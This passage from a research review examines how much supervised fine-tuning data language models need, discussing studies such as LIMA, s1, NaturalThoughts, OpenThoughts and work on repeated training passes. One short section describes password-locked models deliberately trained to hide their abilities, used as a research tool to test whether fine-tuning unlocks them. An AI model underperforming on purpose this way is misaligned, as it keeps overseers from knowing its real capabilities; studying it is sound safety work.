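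They acknowledge that their vectors may not have captured what the distilled models learned. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* instead mapped internal features between the models and concluded that SFT mostly repurposes reasoning features the base model already has. But steering those features improved base models by only 3.46%, far from reproducing a reasoning model.

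DeepSeek trained its distilled models on 800,000 examples, so neither result shows what fine-tuning on 1,000 does. A model has much less opportunity to learn new steps in a few hundred parameter updates, so a model fine-tuned the way s1 was might be easier to imitate by steering. Running Venhoff and colleagues' method on s1 and its starting model would test this fairly directly.

### Ten examples and the format of a solution

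In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on just ten step-by-step solutions, then repeated the experiment with damaged versions of those solutions.

| Ten training examples | MATH500 (%) | Average of five mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 81.2 | 64.0 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 79.2 | 62.6 |
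| Steps in the wrong order | 69.8 | 52.4 |
| Garbled characters | 64.4 | 51.6 |
| Mismatched solutions | 48.4 | 46.7 |
| Final answers only | 16.8 | 8.3 |

Fine-tuning on each of five random sets of ten examples gave MATH500 scores within about a point of each other, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of examples. Prompting didn't work as well here as it does for chat. Two worked examples in the prompt lowered the base model's score on MATH500 slightly and halved it on GSM8K.

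Yang and colleagues conclude that the model was imitating the format of a solution and had not become better at reasoning. Ten examples surely can't teach much mathematics. But training on damaged examples worked clearly worse than training on correct ones, except when only the answers were wrong, and mismatched solutions left the model below its starting score on MATH500, so content must matter to some extent. The choice of model also makes the gain look larger, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised much of MATH500 and other work found that adapting to a prompt format alone improves its scores.

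Format is also not fully separate from "genuine" reasoning, because writing out the steps is part of a language model's computation. A model trained to skip the steps averaged 8.3%. If a model trained on ten examples writes out steps that lead to the right answer far more often, it is using an ability to reason that it already had.

Yang and colleagues argue that such reasoning is fragile, citing earlier research in which the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by 16.49% on hard variations of familiar problems. That drop is a good reason to distrust scores on well-known tests, but it doesn't show what the ten examples taught the small model, because o1-mini is a different model that wasn't fine-tuned on them. A direct test would compare the small model's accuracy on the altered problems before and after fine-tuning.

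### When another model's text does harm

A small change in a model's style can hide an ability as well as reveal one. In experiments from 2026, researchers fine-tuned several models on other models' answers to everyday chat prompts. Scores for instruction following and multiple-choice knowledge mostly held up, but some of the models became much worse at competition mathematics, sometimes even when the answers came from a stronger model.

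The model still had the ability it seemed to have lost. When the researchers marked prompts as mode A or mode B and used the other model's text only in mode B, the model did worse in mode B but kept its full ability in mode A. A little training on its own earlier chat answers, unrelated to the tests, usually restored most of the lost performance. Most likely, the model had picked up the other model's way of laying out its reasoning and couldn't reason well in it.

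Other studies also find that SFT on another model's outputs has side effects. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) trained Qwen3-14B models on mathematics alone and found that those trained with SFT often lost general abilities, while those trained with reinforcement learning kept them. The paper's published version attributes the difference to the source of the training text. Models keep their general abilities better when they learn from their own outputs, whether through reinforcement learning or supervised training. *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, by Rajani, Gema and colleagues, similarly argues that reinforcement learning amplifies existing abilities while SFT replaces them.

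Some of the damage may be temporary. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, performance outside the training subject first falls during SFT on long reasoning, then recovers and improves if training continues. A model trained only briefly on a small dataset could be tested when its performance is lowest.

s1 and LIMO learned from other models' text and still improved a great deal, including on science questions. Their traces were long solutions to hard problems, so the style they taught was one that suits such problems. A chat answer teaches a style too, but it may be a poor one for mathematics.

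### Abilities hidden on purpose

In all these experiments, researchers have to infer what the model could do before fine-tuning. With the password-locked models of Greenblatt and Roger, they can measure it by testing the model with the password. If the model reaches the same score without the password after fine-tuning on a handful of examples, as it often did, the fine-tuning almost certainly unlocked the ability, since so few examples could hardly have taught it again. If the score stays lower, the fine-tuning has failed to unlock at least some of the ability.

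But the models in the main experiments had been fine-tuned to hide their abilities, and abilities hidden this way may be unusually easy to recover with more fine-tuning. An ability that a model picked up from scattered pretraining text and has never fully used could be much harder to bring out.

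## Whether more task examples keep raising benchmark scores

If fine-tuning mostly teaches a model which format to use, extra examples should stop helping soon after the model learns it. In the LIMA study, grades stopped rising as the dataset grew, but the grading scale did not measure accuracy. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) mostly used tests with right and wrong answers, and found that scores kept rising.

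They read the hypothesis as three claims: a model learns its knowledge entirely in pretraining, later training mostly changes style and adds no new capabilities, and a small number of examples can saturate performance on a task. This is stronger than what Zhou and colleagues wrote, which was that a model learns its knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining. A dataset can also be enough to train a decent assistant without giving the best attainable score.

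### Scores that grow with the dataset

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on four kinds of task. They avoided instruction-tuned models because developers had probably already trained those heavily on similar tasks.

| Task | Training examples available | Test |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 7,500 from GSM8K | GSM8K |
| Multihop questions | 2,700 from SubQA | 100 held-out SubQA questions |
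| Programming | 10,000 from StarCoder Self-Align | HumanEval+ |
| Instruction following | 5,000 from Conifer or 15,000 from Dolly | IFEval |

A multihop question requires more than one step of recall. For example, if a question asks which government post the star of a certain film later held, the model must first identify the star as Shirley Temple.

The researchers trained separate models on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many as the dataset contained, always for three epochs. They report that scores on every task followed a power law:

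$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

Here $P$ is the score in per cent, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. Ten times as much data multiplies the score by $10^{1/b}$, so a larger $b$ means slower growth. If $b$ is 10, the multiplier is about 1.26, and a model that scores 40% with 1,000 examples should score about 50% with 10,000. The table gives the multiplier for the smaller models, with the fitted $b$ in brackets.

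| Task | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1.35 (7.66) | 1.59 (4.97) | 1.52 (5.47) |
| Multihop questions | 1.34 (7.77) | 1.35 (7.75) | 1.28 (9.39) |
| Programming | 1.10 (23.43) | 1.14 (17.47) | 1.38 (7.11) |
| Instruction following, Conifer | 1.21 (11.90) | 1.28 (9.28) | 1.26 (10.00) |
| Instruction following, Dolly | 1.12 (21.12) | 1.16 (15.15) | 1.17 (14.54) |

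The results are therefore stronger evidence against small datasets in mathematics than in programming. According to the formula, going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds more than 12 points to Llama 3 8B's score in mathematics but only about three in programming.

The formula can't hold for very large datasets, because a score can't exceed 100%. For Llama 3 8B in mathematics, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66, which gives 35.5% with 100 examples, 48.0% with 1,000 and 62.4% with 7,500. It would reach 100% at about 280,000 examples and 118% at a million. Raghavendra and colleagues compare their result to the scaling laws of pretraining, but those describe the loss, which doesn't have this ceiling. Each curve is also based on only about five dataset sizes, so a different formula might fit just as well. It is safer to conclude only that scores were still rising at the largest dataset sizes tested.

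Larger models started with higher scores. In mathematics, the formula for Llama 3 70B gives about 69% with 1,000 examples, compared with 47–48% for the 8B model. For larger models, each tenfold increase in examples adds more points than the one before, although each additional example still adds less than the last. Raghavendra and colleagues' claim that larger models improve at an increasing rate as data grows is true only of the tenfold increases.

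Leaked test problems probably don't explain the growth, because the researchers saw a similar trend when they also tested their mathematics models on GSM1k, a private test that resembles GSM8K.

### Preferred answers and correct answers

In one experiment, two versions of Llama 3 8B were fine-tuned, one on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o then compared their answers, using the prompt from the LIMA study.

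| | School mathematics (%) | Multihop questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, LIMA examples | 14.7 | 21 |
| Correct, task examples | 46.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4o prefers the LIMA model | 84.4 | 20 |
| GPT-4o prefers the task model | 0.24 | 57 |
| Neither | 14.2 | 23 |

In mathematics, GPT-4o almost never preferred the task model's answers, although that model was right three times as often as the LIMA model. The task model scored 31.8 percentage points higher, so on at least 31.8% of the problems it was right and the LIMA model was wrong or failed to answer. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model in all but 15.6% of cases. If it judged the same answers that the test scored, it chose a wrong answer over a correct one on at least 16% of the problems, or more than 200 of them.

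Style is the likely reason. The GSM8K examples teach the model to answer in a terse series of questions and calculations, while LIMA's teach it to write like a helpful assistant. The multihop examples use a more readable format that announces a step-by-step answer, so style may also partly explain why GPT-4o's judgments agreed with accuracy there. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a single preference vote can mislead on reasoning tasks.

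*Style Outweighs Substance* tested a similar weakness by altering one model's answers in different ways and having a language model judge them again. Changing an important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

The comparison with LIMA's data is strong evidence against relying on preference votes. It isn't evidence against small datasets, because both datasets had 1,000 examples and the GSM8K examples led to much higher accuracy. Some of that gap may come from format, because the GSM8K examples taught the model to present its answer in the way the test requires.

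### Format errors and reasoning errors

To find out what improved, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers from four versions of each model: the base model and those trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full dataset. GPT-4o checked each answer separately for format errors, reasoning errors and, in mathematics, calculation errors. An answer could have more than one kind of error.

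Format errors fell to a stable level after about 100 examples, which is what the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. Reasoning and calculation errors kept falling as the dataset grew. For Llama 3 8B, the total number of mistakes tracked reasoning errors more closely than format errors, with $r^2$ values of 0.98 and 0.93 in mathematics and 0.99 and 0.83 on multihop questions. (An $r^2$ of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.)

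The correlations add little to the argument. Each appears to rest on only four versions of the model, and the counts are not independent. GPT-4o checked only wrong answers for reasoning errors, and most wrong answers to a reasoning problem probably contain one, so if the number of wrong answers falls, the number of reasoning errors almost has to fall too. Format errors levelled off quickly, which is more informative because it means that something other than format produced the later gains.

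### More examples or more training?

Every model trained for three epochs, so models with more examples also received more parameter updates. Raghavendra and colleagues partly offset this by using larger batches for larger datasets. Their smaller models received about 150 updates with 100 examples, 375 with 1,000 and 1,400 with 7,500. Over that range, the data grew 75-fold and the updates about ninefold.

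The rise could still come from either the additional examples or the additional training updates. Moon and colleagues found that training on 1,000 examples for 15 epochs gave much better chat models than training for three, so the models trained on small datasets here may have stopped too early. Training them on the same few examples for as many updates as the model trained on the full dataset would have tested this.

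The number of examples is also a poor measure of how much training data a model gets. The 1,000 traces in s1 contain 4.7 million tokens. The 7,500 GSM8K solutions would need to average more than 600 tokens to match that, and most are only a few lines long. So a result about thousands of short solutions doesn't contradict a result about 1,000 very long traces.

### An old skill made more reliable

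Even if extra examples do reduce reasoning errors, they may be making the model more reliable at a skill it already had rather than teaching it to reason. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue this about Llama 2 7B in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*. The model's GSM8K score rose from 26.7% after training on 940 examples to 50.2% with 7,500, and to 82.6% with 960,000 generated by GPT-4 Turbo.

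The fitted power laws also carry over poorly to other experiments. For Llama 2 7B with 7,500 GSM8K examples, the formula from Raghavendra and colleagues predicts about 21%, less than half the score Li and colleagues measured.

The main evidence that the model already had the skill comes from giving it 256 attempts at each problem. After training on 7,500 examples, it solved 97.7% of GSM8K problems and 72.0% of MATH problems at least once, although only 48.2% and 7.9% of its individual answers were correct. Training on more data greatly raised the share of correct answers but hardly changed the share of problems solved at least once. Li and colleagues conclude that the model could already solve the problems and that further training made it more consistent.

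They explain the gain with a simple model. If a solution takes $s$ steps and each is correct with the same probability, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (\text{accuracy per step})^s$$

Accuracy per step rose from an estimated 78.9% with 7,500 examples to an estimated 94.2% with 960,000. On a four-step problem, this would raise the chance of a correct solution from 39% to 79%. A modest gain in reliability at each step can therefore look like a large gain in ability. Calculation errors also fell faster than reasoning errors, which is consistent with a model that could often choose the right method but made mistakes carrying it out.

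The argument has weaknesses. A score of 97.7% leaves almost no room for improvement, so the GSM8K result can't show whether more data would have added new abilities. The MATH result is better evidence because the score had room to rise, but with 256 attempts, some of the correct answers may be due to luck. Li and colleagues also measured the 256 attempts after fine-tuning on 7,500 examples. They assumed that fine-tuning doesn't add capabilities, which is the point in dispute.

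Still, their results make it hard to infer from a rising score that the model has learned a new skill. They suggest that a small dataset doesn't give the best score, but the model may still have had the ability beforehand. Whether practice on hundreds of thousands of examples counts as "superficial" depends on the definition, and a 2026 proposal would define the term more precisely using program length.

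### Learning new facts

Facts are a cleaner test than skills, because a model can't have learned about an event before it happened. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff for Llama 3 8B's pretraining data. For each event, they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a multihop question, such as who that artist's father is.

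They compared the base model with a version already fine-tuned on multihop questions about older facts. They supplied the new facts either by fine-tuning on the direct questions and their answers or by putting the relevant event in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Direct, base | Direct, tuned | Multihop, base | Multihop, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new facts | 8 | 32 | 12 | 27 |
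| Fine-tuned on the facts | 65 | 81 | 37 | 55 |
| Relevant fact in the prompt | 49 | 86 | 34 | 71 |

The direct scores after fine-tuning mostly measure memorisation, since the model had trained on those questions. The multihop scores are more interesting because the model had to combine a new fact with an old one. The base model's rise from 12% to 37% is good evidence that fine-tuning can add usable knowledge.

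Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that tuning a model for reasoning helps it absorb new facts, but their figures support this only weakly. Fine-tuning on the facts raised the multihop score by 25 points for the base model and 28 for the tuned one, a difference of three questions. Most of the tuned model's lead existed before it was trained on any news. But when the fact was in the prompt, the tuned model gained 44 points and the base model only 22. The earlier tuning clearly helped the model use a fact in its prompt, but may not have helped it learn new facts through fine-tuning.

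Learning facts this way can also damage what a model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and factual questions generated from Wikidata. They prompted the base model many times with each question and classed the fact as unknown if it never gave the correct answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts.

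The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped after five to ten epochs, when performance on held-out questions peaked, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did little harm. If it continued for 50 epochs, the model learned them all and got worse at answering other questions. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear formula for accuracy on the test questions:

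$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$|D|$ is the size of the dataset, and the two $N$s are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. If half of the dataset is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and one that has learned everything about 36.4%.

The damage was greatest when the model knew none of the facts in the dataset. On test questions that the base model had always answered correctly when choosing its most probable answer, accuracy was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 epochs. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a possible reason, which is that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

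The most useful examples were facts the base model sometimes got right. With early stopping, training only on these gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts the model always got right and 37.5% for unknown facts. This supports the view that fine-tuning works best when it makes existing knowledge easier to use, though it can also add new facts. The experiment with 100 news events tested only questions about those events, so it couldn't have detected the damage.

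### Evidence from larger datasets

General chat ability and mathematics seem to need different amounts of data. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 to 33 billion parameters on increasingly large portions of three datasets. Chat ability appeared with about 1,000 examples and then improved slowly, while mathematics kept improving with more data. These results agree with those of LIMA and of Raghavendra and colleagues. But a language model scores the chat test, MT-Bench, so the slow rise may partly reflect which kinds of answers that model scores highly.

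The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 project tested fine-tuning on up to 939,000 examples. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the average score kept rising up to the full dataset, with large gains on GSM8K, although TruthfulQA scores fell. The developers stopped there because they had set aside their other prompts for a later stage of training, so the average might have kept rising with more examples.

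Much of the benefit of such a large dataset comes from covering many tasks. When the developers removed the mathematics data, the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score fell from 76.2% to 64.1%, but most scores outside mathematics changed by only a point or two. Removing a group of synthetic datasets lowered its IFEval score from 72.8% to 53.6%. Those datasets included about 30,000 examples covering the same 25 kinds of instruction as IFEval, so part of the gain came from practice on what the benchmark tests. Both drops are far larger than the variation between training runs, whose average scores ranged from 59.8% to 60.1%.

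A well-chosen set of examples can also match a much larger one. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* selected examples from a pool of 5.8 million by their similarity to sample questions from seven tests. Llama 2 7B averaged 50.8% after training on 326,000 selected examples and 50.9% after training on the whole pool. Training on more than a million selected examples produced a higher average than either. Training a separate model for each test on 10,000 examples produced an average of 50.5%. A narrow task may therefore need far fewer examples than a general assistant, though 10,000 is still ten times as many as LIMA used.

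Li and colleagues found that even a large number of examples can help little if they are the wrong kind. They tested 70-billion-parameter models on a Hungarian school-leaving mathematics exam. A model trained on 480,000 examples modelled on GSM8K scored 22%, while one trained on 120,000 examples modelled on the harder MATH problems scored 51%.

*Style Outweighs Substance* goes further and claims that dataset size and prompt variety are the best predictors of performance after SFT. Among models trained on published datasets, those trained on larger datasets tended to score higher on knowledge, instruction following and safety, but not on ratings from a language-model judge. The datasets differ in much more than size, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that adds examples from the same source. A model trained on one collection of 400,000 mathematics examples averaged only 3.3% on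 the study's mathematics tests, about the same as a model trained on a general dataset of 106,000 examples.

Developers of open models still fine-tune on large datasets. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists about 2.2 million examples for training its instruction-following model and 2.9 million for its reasoning model. This doesn't prove that they need so many, but a related model provides some evidence that fine-tuning can teach more than a format. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports significantly better results for its instruction-following version when training started from a model already fine-tuned on reasoning, even though the later stage used data with the reasoning traces removed and so taught a different format. Some of the benefit may simply have come from more training.

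## Whether more reasoning examples, or more passes over the same ones, keep helping

With short task examples, scores tend to keep rising as the dataset grows, roughly along a power law. Results for long reasoning traces look contradictory, since s1 gained almost nothing from 59 times as much data, while two other projects reported gains up to hundreds of thousands of examples. The results differ partly because of how long each team trained on each dataset, and partly because of the teacher models, student models and tests they chose.

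### s1 with 59 times the data

Muennighoff and colleagues trained one model on 1,000 examples and another on their full pool of 59,000. The model trained on the full pool solved one more problem than the other on AIME 2024 (53.3% against 50.0%), one fewer on MATH500 (92.8% against 93.0%) and one more on GPQA Diamond (58.1% against 57.6%).

AIME has too few problems to show whether the curve is as flat as it looks. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −13.3 to +20.0 points, so training on the full pool could add as many as six correct answers out of 30. The interval on MATH500 is much narrower, but both models already scored above 92% there, which left little room for improvement.

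The full run used 56 times as much compute as s1 on 59 times as many examples, so it probably made about five passes over each example, as s1 did. If so, the model got far more parameter updates as well as more examples, and neither made a visible difference. One reason may be that a student trained on only 1,000 of Gemini's traces was already within ten points of Gemini's 60.0% on AIME 2024, and more text from a teacher only slightly better than the student may not add much. Students can still outperform their teachers, as one of QwQ's did.

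### The model trained on 800,000 examples

DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model learned from 800,000 examples. The closest comparison is with s1.1, because both learned from R1's traces.

| Test | s1.1, 1,000 examples (%) | DeepSeek's model, 800,000 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 72.6 or 58.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0 | 49.6 |
| MATH500 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.6 | 62.1 |

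Only AIME 2024 shows a large advantage for 800 times the data, and only if the higher of the two scores in the s1 paper is right. That score gives a gap of 16 points, which is only about 1.3 standard errors for two single runs on 30 problems. Bespoke-32B, trained on 17,000 of R1's traces, beat s1.1 on AIME 2024 with 63.3% but did slightly worse on MATH500 (93.0%) and GPQA Diamond (58.1%).

These models also differ in more than dataset size. DeepSeek chose its own questions, used its own training settings, and started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, while s1.1 started from the instruction-tuned version. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the extra 799,000 examples helped.

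### Random samples of up to 500,000 traces

A better test would change only the number of examples and keep the source of questions, the teacher and the student the same. Li, Emad and colleagues (2025) came fairly close in *NaturalThoughts*. They had R1 answer questions from NaturalReasoning, a collection of 2.8 million questions on many subjects, and fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on random samples of the results.

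Besides MATH500 and GPQA Diamond, they used two much larger tests of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions) and SuperGPQA (26,529 questions). On tests of that size, chance changes a score by less than a percentage point.

| Student | Random examples | GPQA Diamond (%) | MATH500 (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | SuperGPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 29.0 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 21.9 |
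| | 1,000 | 37.1 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 27.3 |
| | 10,000 | 37.6 | 61.3 | 57.8 | 28.8 |
| | 100,000 | 42.5 | 67.5 | 59.8 | 31.2 |
| | 500,000 | 48.3 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 34.1 | 69.7 | 56.5 | 29.5 |
| | 10,000 | 41.8 | 79.0 | 59.7 | 31.2 |
| | 100,000 | 42.6 | 80.8 | 62.7 | 32.8 |
| | 500,000 | 48.6 | 83.1 | 62.3 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,000 | 63.5 | 86.3 | 78.0 | 46.0 |
| | 10,000 | 65.6 | 87.4 | 78.4 | 48.3 |
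| | 100,000 | 67.6 | 88.5 | 78.9 | 50.6 |

Almost every increase in data raised the score. Li and colleagues present this as evidence against the "less is more" view, and it is if that view means that 1,000 examples give the best attainable score. But the first 1,000 examples raised the smaller Llama model's MMLU-Pro score by 8.9 points, while the next 499,000 added only 5.3. On SuperGPQA, the gains were 5.4 and 4.0 points. The additional examples contributed more than the first 1,000 only on GPQA Diamond and MATH500.

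The 1,000 random examples also did about as well as the s1 questions with R1's traces and beat LIMO's 817 examples on all four tests. This is a useful test of whether careful curation helps, although the student was a small Llama model and only one of the tests was purely mathematical.

Li and colleagues report that performance doesn't saturate at 500,000 examples. For random samples this is true of most of the results, but the smaller Llama gained only 0.1 points on SuperGPQA from the last 400,000 examples, and Qwen's MMLU-Pro score fell slightly. Another set gained almost nothing at all. It contained questions on which R1 and a model without long reasoning had disagreed, which Li and colleagues took as a sign of difficulty. The smaller Llama's GPQA Diamond score was 45.2% with 100,000 of these examples and 45.2% with 500,000. (Its MMLU-Pro scores were also identical, so the table may contain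 a copying error.)

### OpenThoughts and its 1.2 million examples

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments to find a good recipe for reasoning data, mostly with 31,600 examples at a time. They then used the best recipe to build OpenThoughts3, which has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. QwQ-32B wrote the solutions. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

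| Test | Before fine-tuning (%) | 100,000 examples (%) | 1.2 million examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 41.0 | 53.3 |
| MATH500 | 70.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, 2023–24 | 36.2 | 43.7 | 64.5 |

Scores on AIME and on LiveCodeBench, a test of 511 programming problems, still rise substantially after the first 100,000 examples, while scores on MATH500 have almost levelled off. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 24.6% on GPQA Diamond, no better than guessing among four options, but Li and colleagues measured 34.1% for the same model. Some of the gain on that test may therefore come from giving answers in a form the scoring program could read.

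Guha and colleagues found that performance on many tests kept improving up to about a million training examples, though with dips and jumps that differences between repeated training and testing runs didn't fully explain. Scores on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by subject experts, didn't improve with more data. Doubling a dataset can also make little difference. In one mathematics experiment, a model trained on 63,200 examples averaged 41.9%, and one trained on a random half of them averaged 41.6%.

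The 1.2 million examples cover only about 75,000 questions, or fewer if some are duplicates, because QwQ answered each question 16 times. Guha and colleagues chose this approach after finding that variety in the questions mattered little. In science, 31,600 examples made from 16 answers to each of about 2,000 questions gave an average of 36.2%, compared with 35.0% for 31,600 questions with one answer each. A larger reasoning dataset can therefore consist largely of new answers to the same questions.

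A large dataset isn't enough by itself. Guha and colleagues trained the same starting model on the 1.4 million examples in AM, another dataset. The resulting model scored 28.3% on AIME 2024, about half the score reached by training on 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples.

### Examples, passes and updates

As with short task examples, a larger dataset usually brings more parameter updates too, and either could raise the score. If a model makes $E$ passes over $N$ examples in batches of $B$, the number of updates is

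$$U = \frac{N E}{B}$$

*NaturalThoughts* doesn't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more training. Li and colleagues made ten passes over 1,000 examples, six over 10,000, and eight over 100,000 and 500,000, with about 400,000 tokens in each batch. The largest run therefore made about 400 times as many updates as the smallest. R1's traces averaged about 3,500 words, so the 1,000-example run made about a hundred updates, a third as many as s1. That run might have scored higher with more training.

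Guha and colleagues searched for good settings at each scale, which makes their curve more trustworthy. They made 13 passes over the smallest datasets and five over the largest, with bigger batches for bigger datasets. By the formula, that is about 130 updates for 316 examples, 73 for 1,000, and 1,230 for 31,600. A run on 100,000 examples made at most 980 updates, yet performance generally kept rising beyond 31,600 examples. More updates can't explain that part of the rise, although each update used four times as many examples as at 31,600 and the learning rate was twice as high.

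### 400 examples shown 128 times

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the number of updates fixed and traded examples for passes. They used batches of one, so

$$400 \times 128 = 51{,}200 \times 1 = 51{,}200 \text{ updates}$$

Two training runs each go through 51,200 solutions, counting repeats. One run uses 51,200 different solutions, and the other uses the same 400 solutions 128 times. Machine learning practitioners would usually expect the run with more variety to produce the better model.

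Kopiczko and colleagues trained three base models on reasoning traces of up to 10,000 tokens, covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and general conversation. The table shows average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, all after 51,200 updates.

| Passes | Different examples | Olmo 3 7B (%) | Qwen3 8B (%) | Qwen3 4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
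| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 18.7 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Repeating the examples beat a single pass for every model, but the largest number of passes wasn't the best choice. Olmo's score levelled off after about 16 passes. Qwen3 8B peaked at 16, while Qwen3 4B peaked at eight and had lost most of its gain by 128. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping when the model can predict nearly every token of its training data. Olmo's top prediction was right for 98.0% of training tokens after 16 passes, and Qwen3 4B's for 96.1% after eight.

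The design slightly favours the single pass, because Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for it. But they trained each configuration with only one random seed, and a single pass is a weak baseline. According to their review of other work, the Olmo 3 developers made two passes over more than two million examples, and LIMO used 15 passes over its own examples.

A second set of experiments separates the effect of more examples from the effect of more passes. Here Olmo learned from mathematics solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. One pass over 6,400 examples gave an average of 10.6%. Quadrupling the number of examples, still with one pass, raised this only to 13.3%. Making four passes over the original 6,400 took the same number of updates and gave 24.1%.

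More examples helped once the model saw each one often enough, but maximizing either the number of examples or the number of passes at the other's expense did not work best. With 16 passes, going from 400 examples to 1,600 raised the average from 26.1% to 35.5%, although that also quadrupled the number of updates. With the same larger number of updates, 800 examples and 32 passes gave only 30.1%.

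### Learning to finish

Much of the benefit of repetition comes from the model learning to reach an answer. A model trained with a single pass over the examples often reasons until it runs out of tokens and never gives one. Kopiczko and colleagues checked for this in Olmo's 792 attempts on GPQA, allowing 30,000 tokens per attempt.

| Passes | Attempts finished (%) | Correct, all attempts (%) | Correct, finished attempts (%) |
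|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8 | 13.3 | 43.0 |
| 4 | 61.6 | 28.2 | 45.7 |
| 16 | 98.6 | 40.0 | 40.6 |

(The overall scores are up to eight points higher than the ones in the paper's main results, for reasons it doesn't explain.)

The overall score tripled, but the accuracy of finished answers didn't improve. The single-pass model may have finished mainly on easier questions, so this comparison probably makes it look better than it was. Still, the model seems to have been able to answer many more questions than it got right, but it lacked the habit of stopping. s1 had the same problem when its training examples ended before the answer.

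Budget forcing would be a good way to test this, because it makes a model answer when it reaches a limit. Kopiczko and colleagues didn't try it. Muennighoff and colleagues used it, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens, when they compared 1,000 examples with 59,000. Neither of their models could lose points simply by failing to stop, which removes one way more training might have raised the score.

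Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the model already has. With more passes, test scores improved even though the loss on held-out traces rose, much as perplexity rose in LIMA. Repeating 200 examples also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge across 57 subjects, less than single passes over larger datasets did. These results fit the suggestion but don't establish it, and Kopiczko and colleagues call the cause an open problem.

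### When training stops too early

The April 2026 study *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* supports repetition, using larger models and more ordinary batches. It fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-14B on mathematics traces under three schedules, each with 640 updates.

| Examples | Batch size | Passes | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
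| None | | | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| 20,000 | 32 | 1 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 45.4 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 61.7 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 | 256 | 8 | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 | 68.9 |

Eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000 by 13 points on both AIME and GPQA Diamond. Eight passes over all 20,000 scored even higher. Some of that improvement may come from the larger batches, since the model trained on eight times as many solutions in total, but more varied data probably helped too.

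Eight passes over the data improved the model at mathematics, science and following instructions. A single pass greatly improved mathematics, barely changed science, and made the model worse at following instructions. Judging SFT by the single pass alone would have been misleading. Earlier researchers had seen similar results and concluded that SFT on mathematics doesn't carry over to other subjects.

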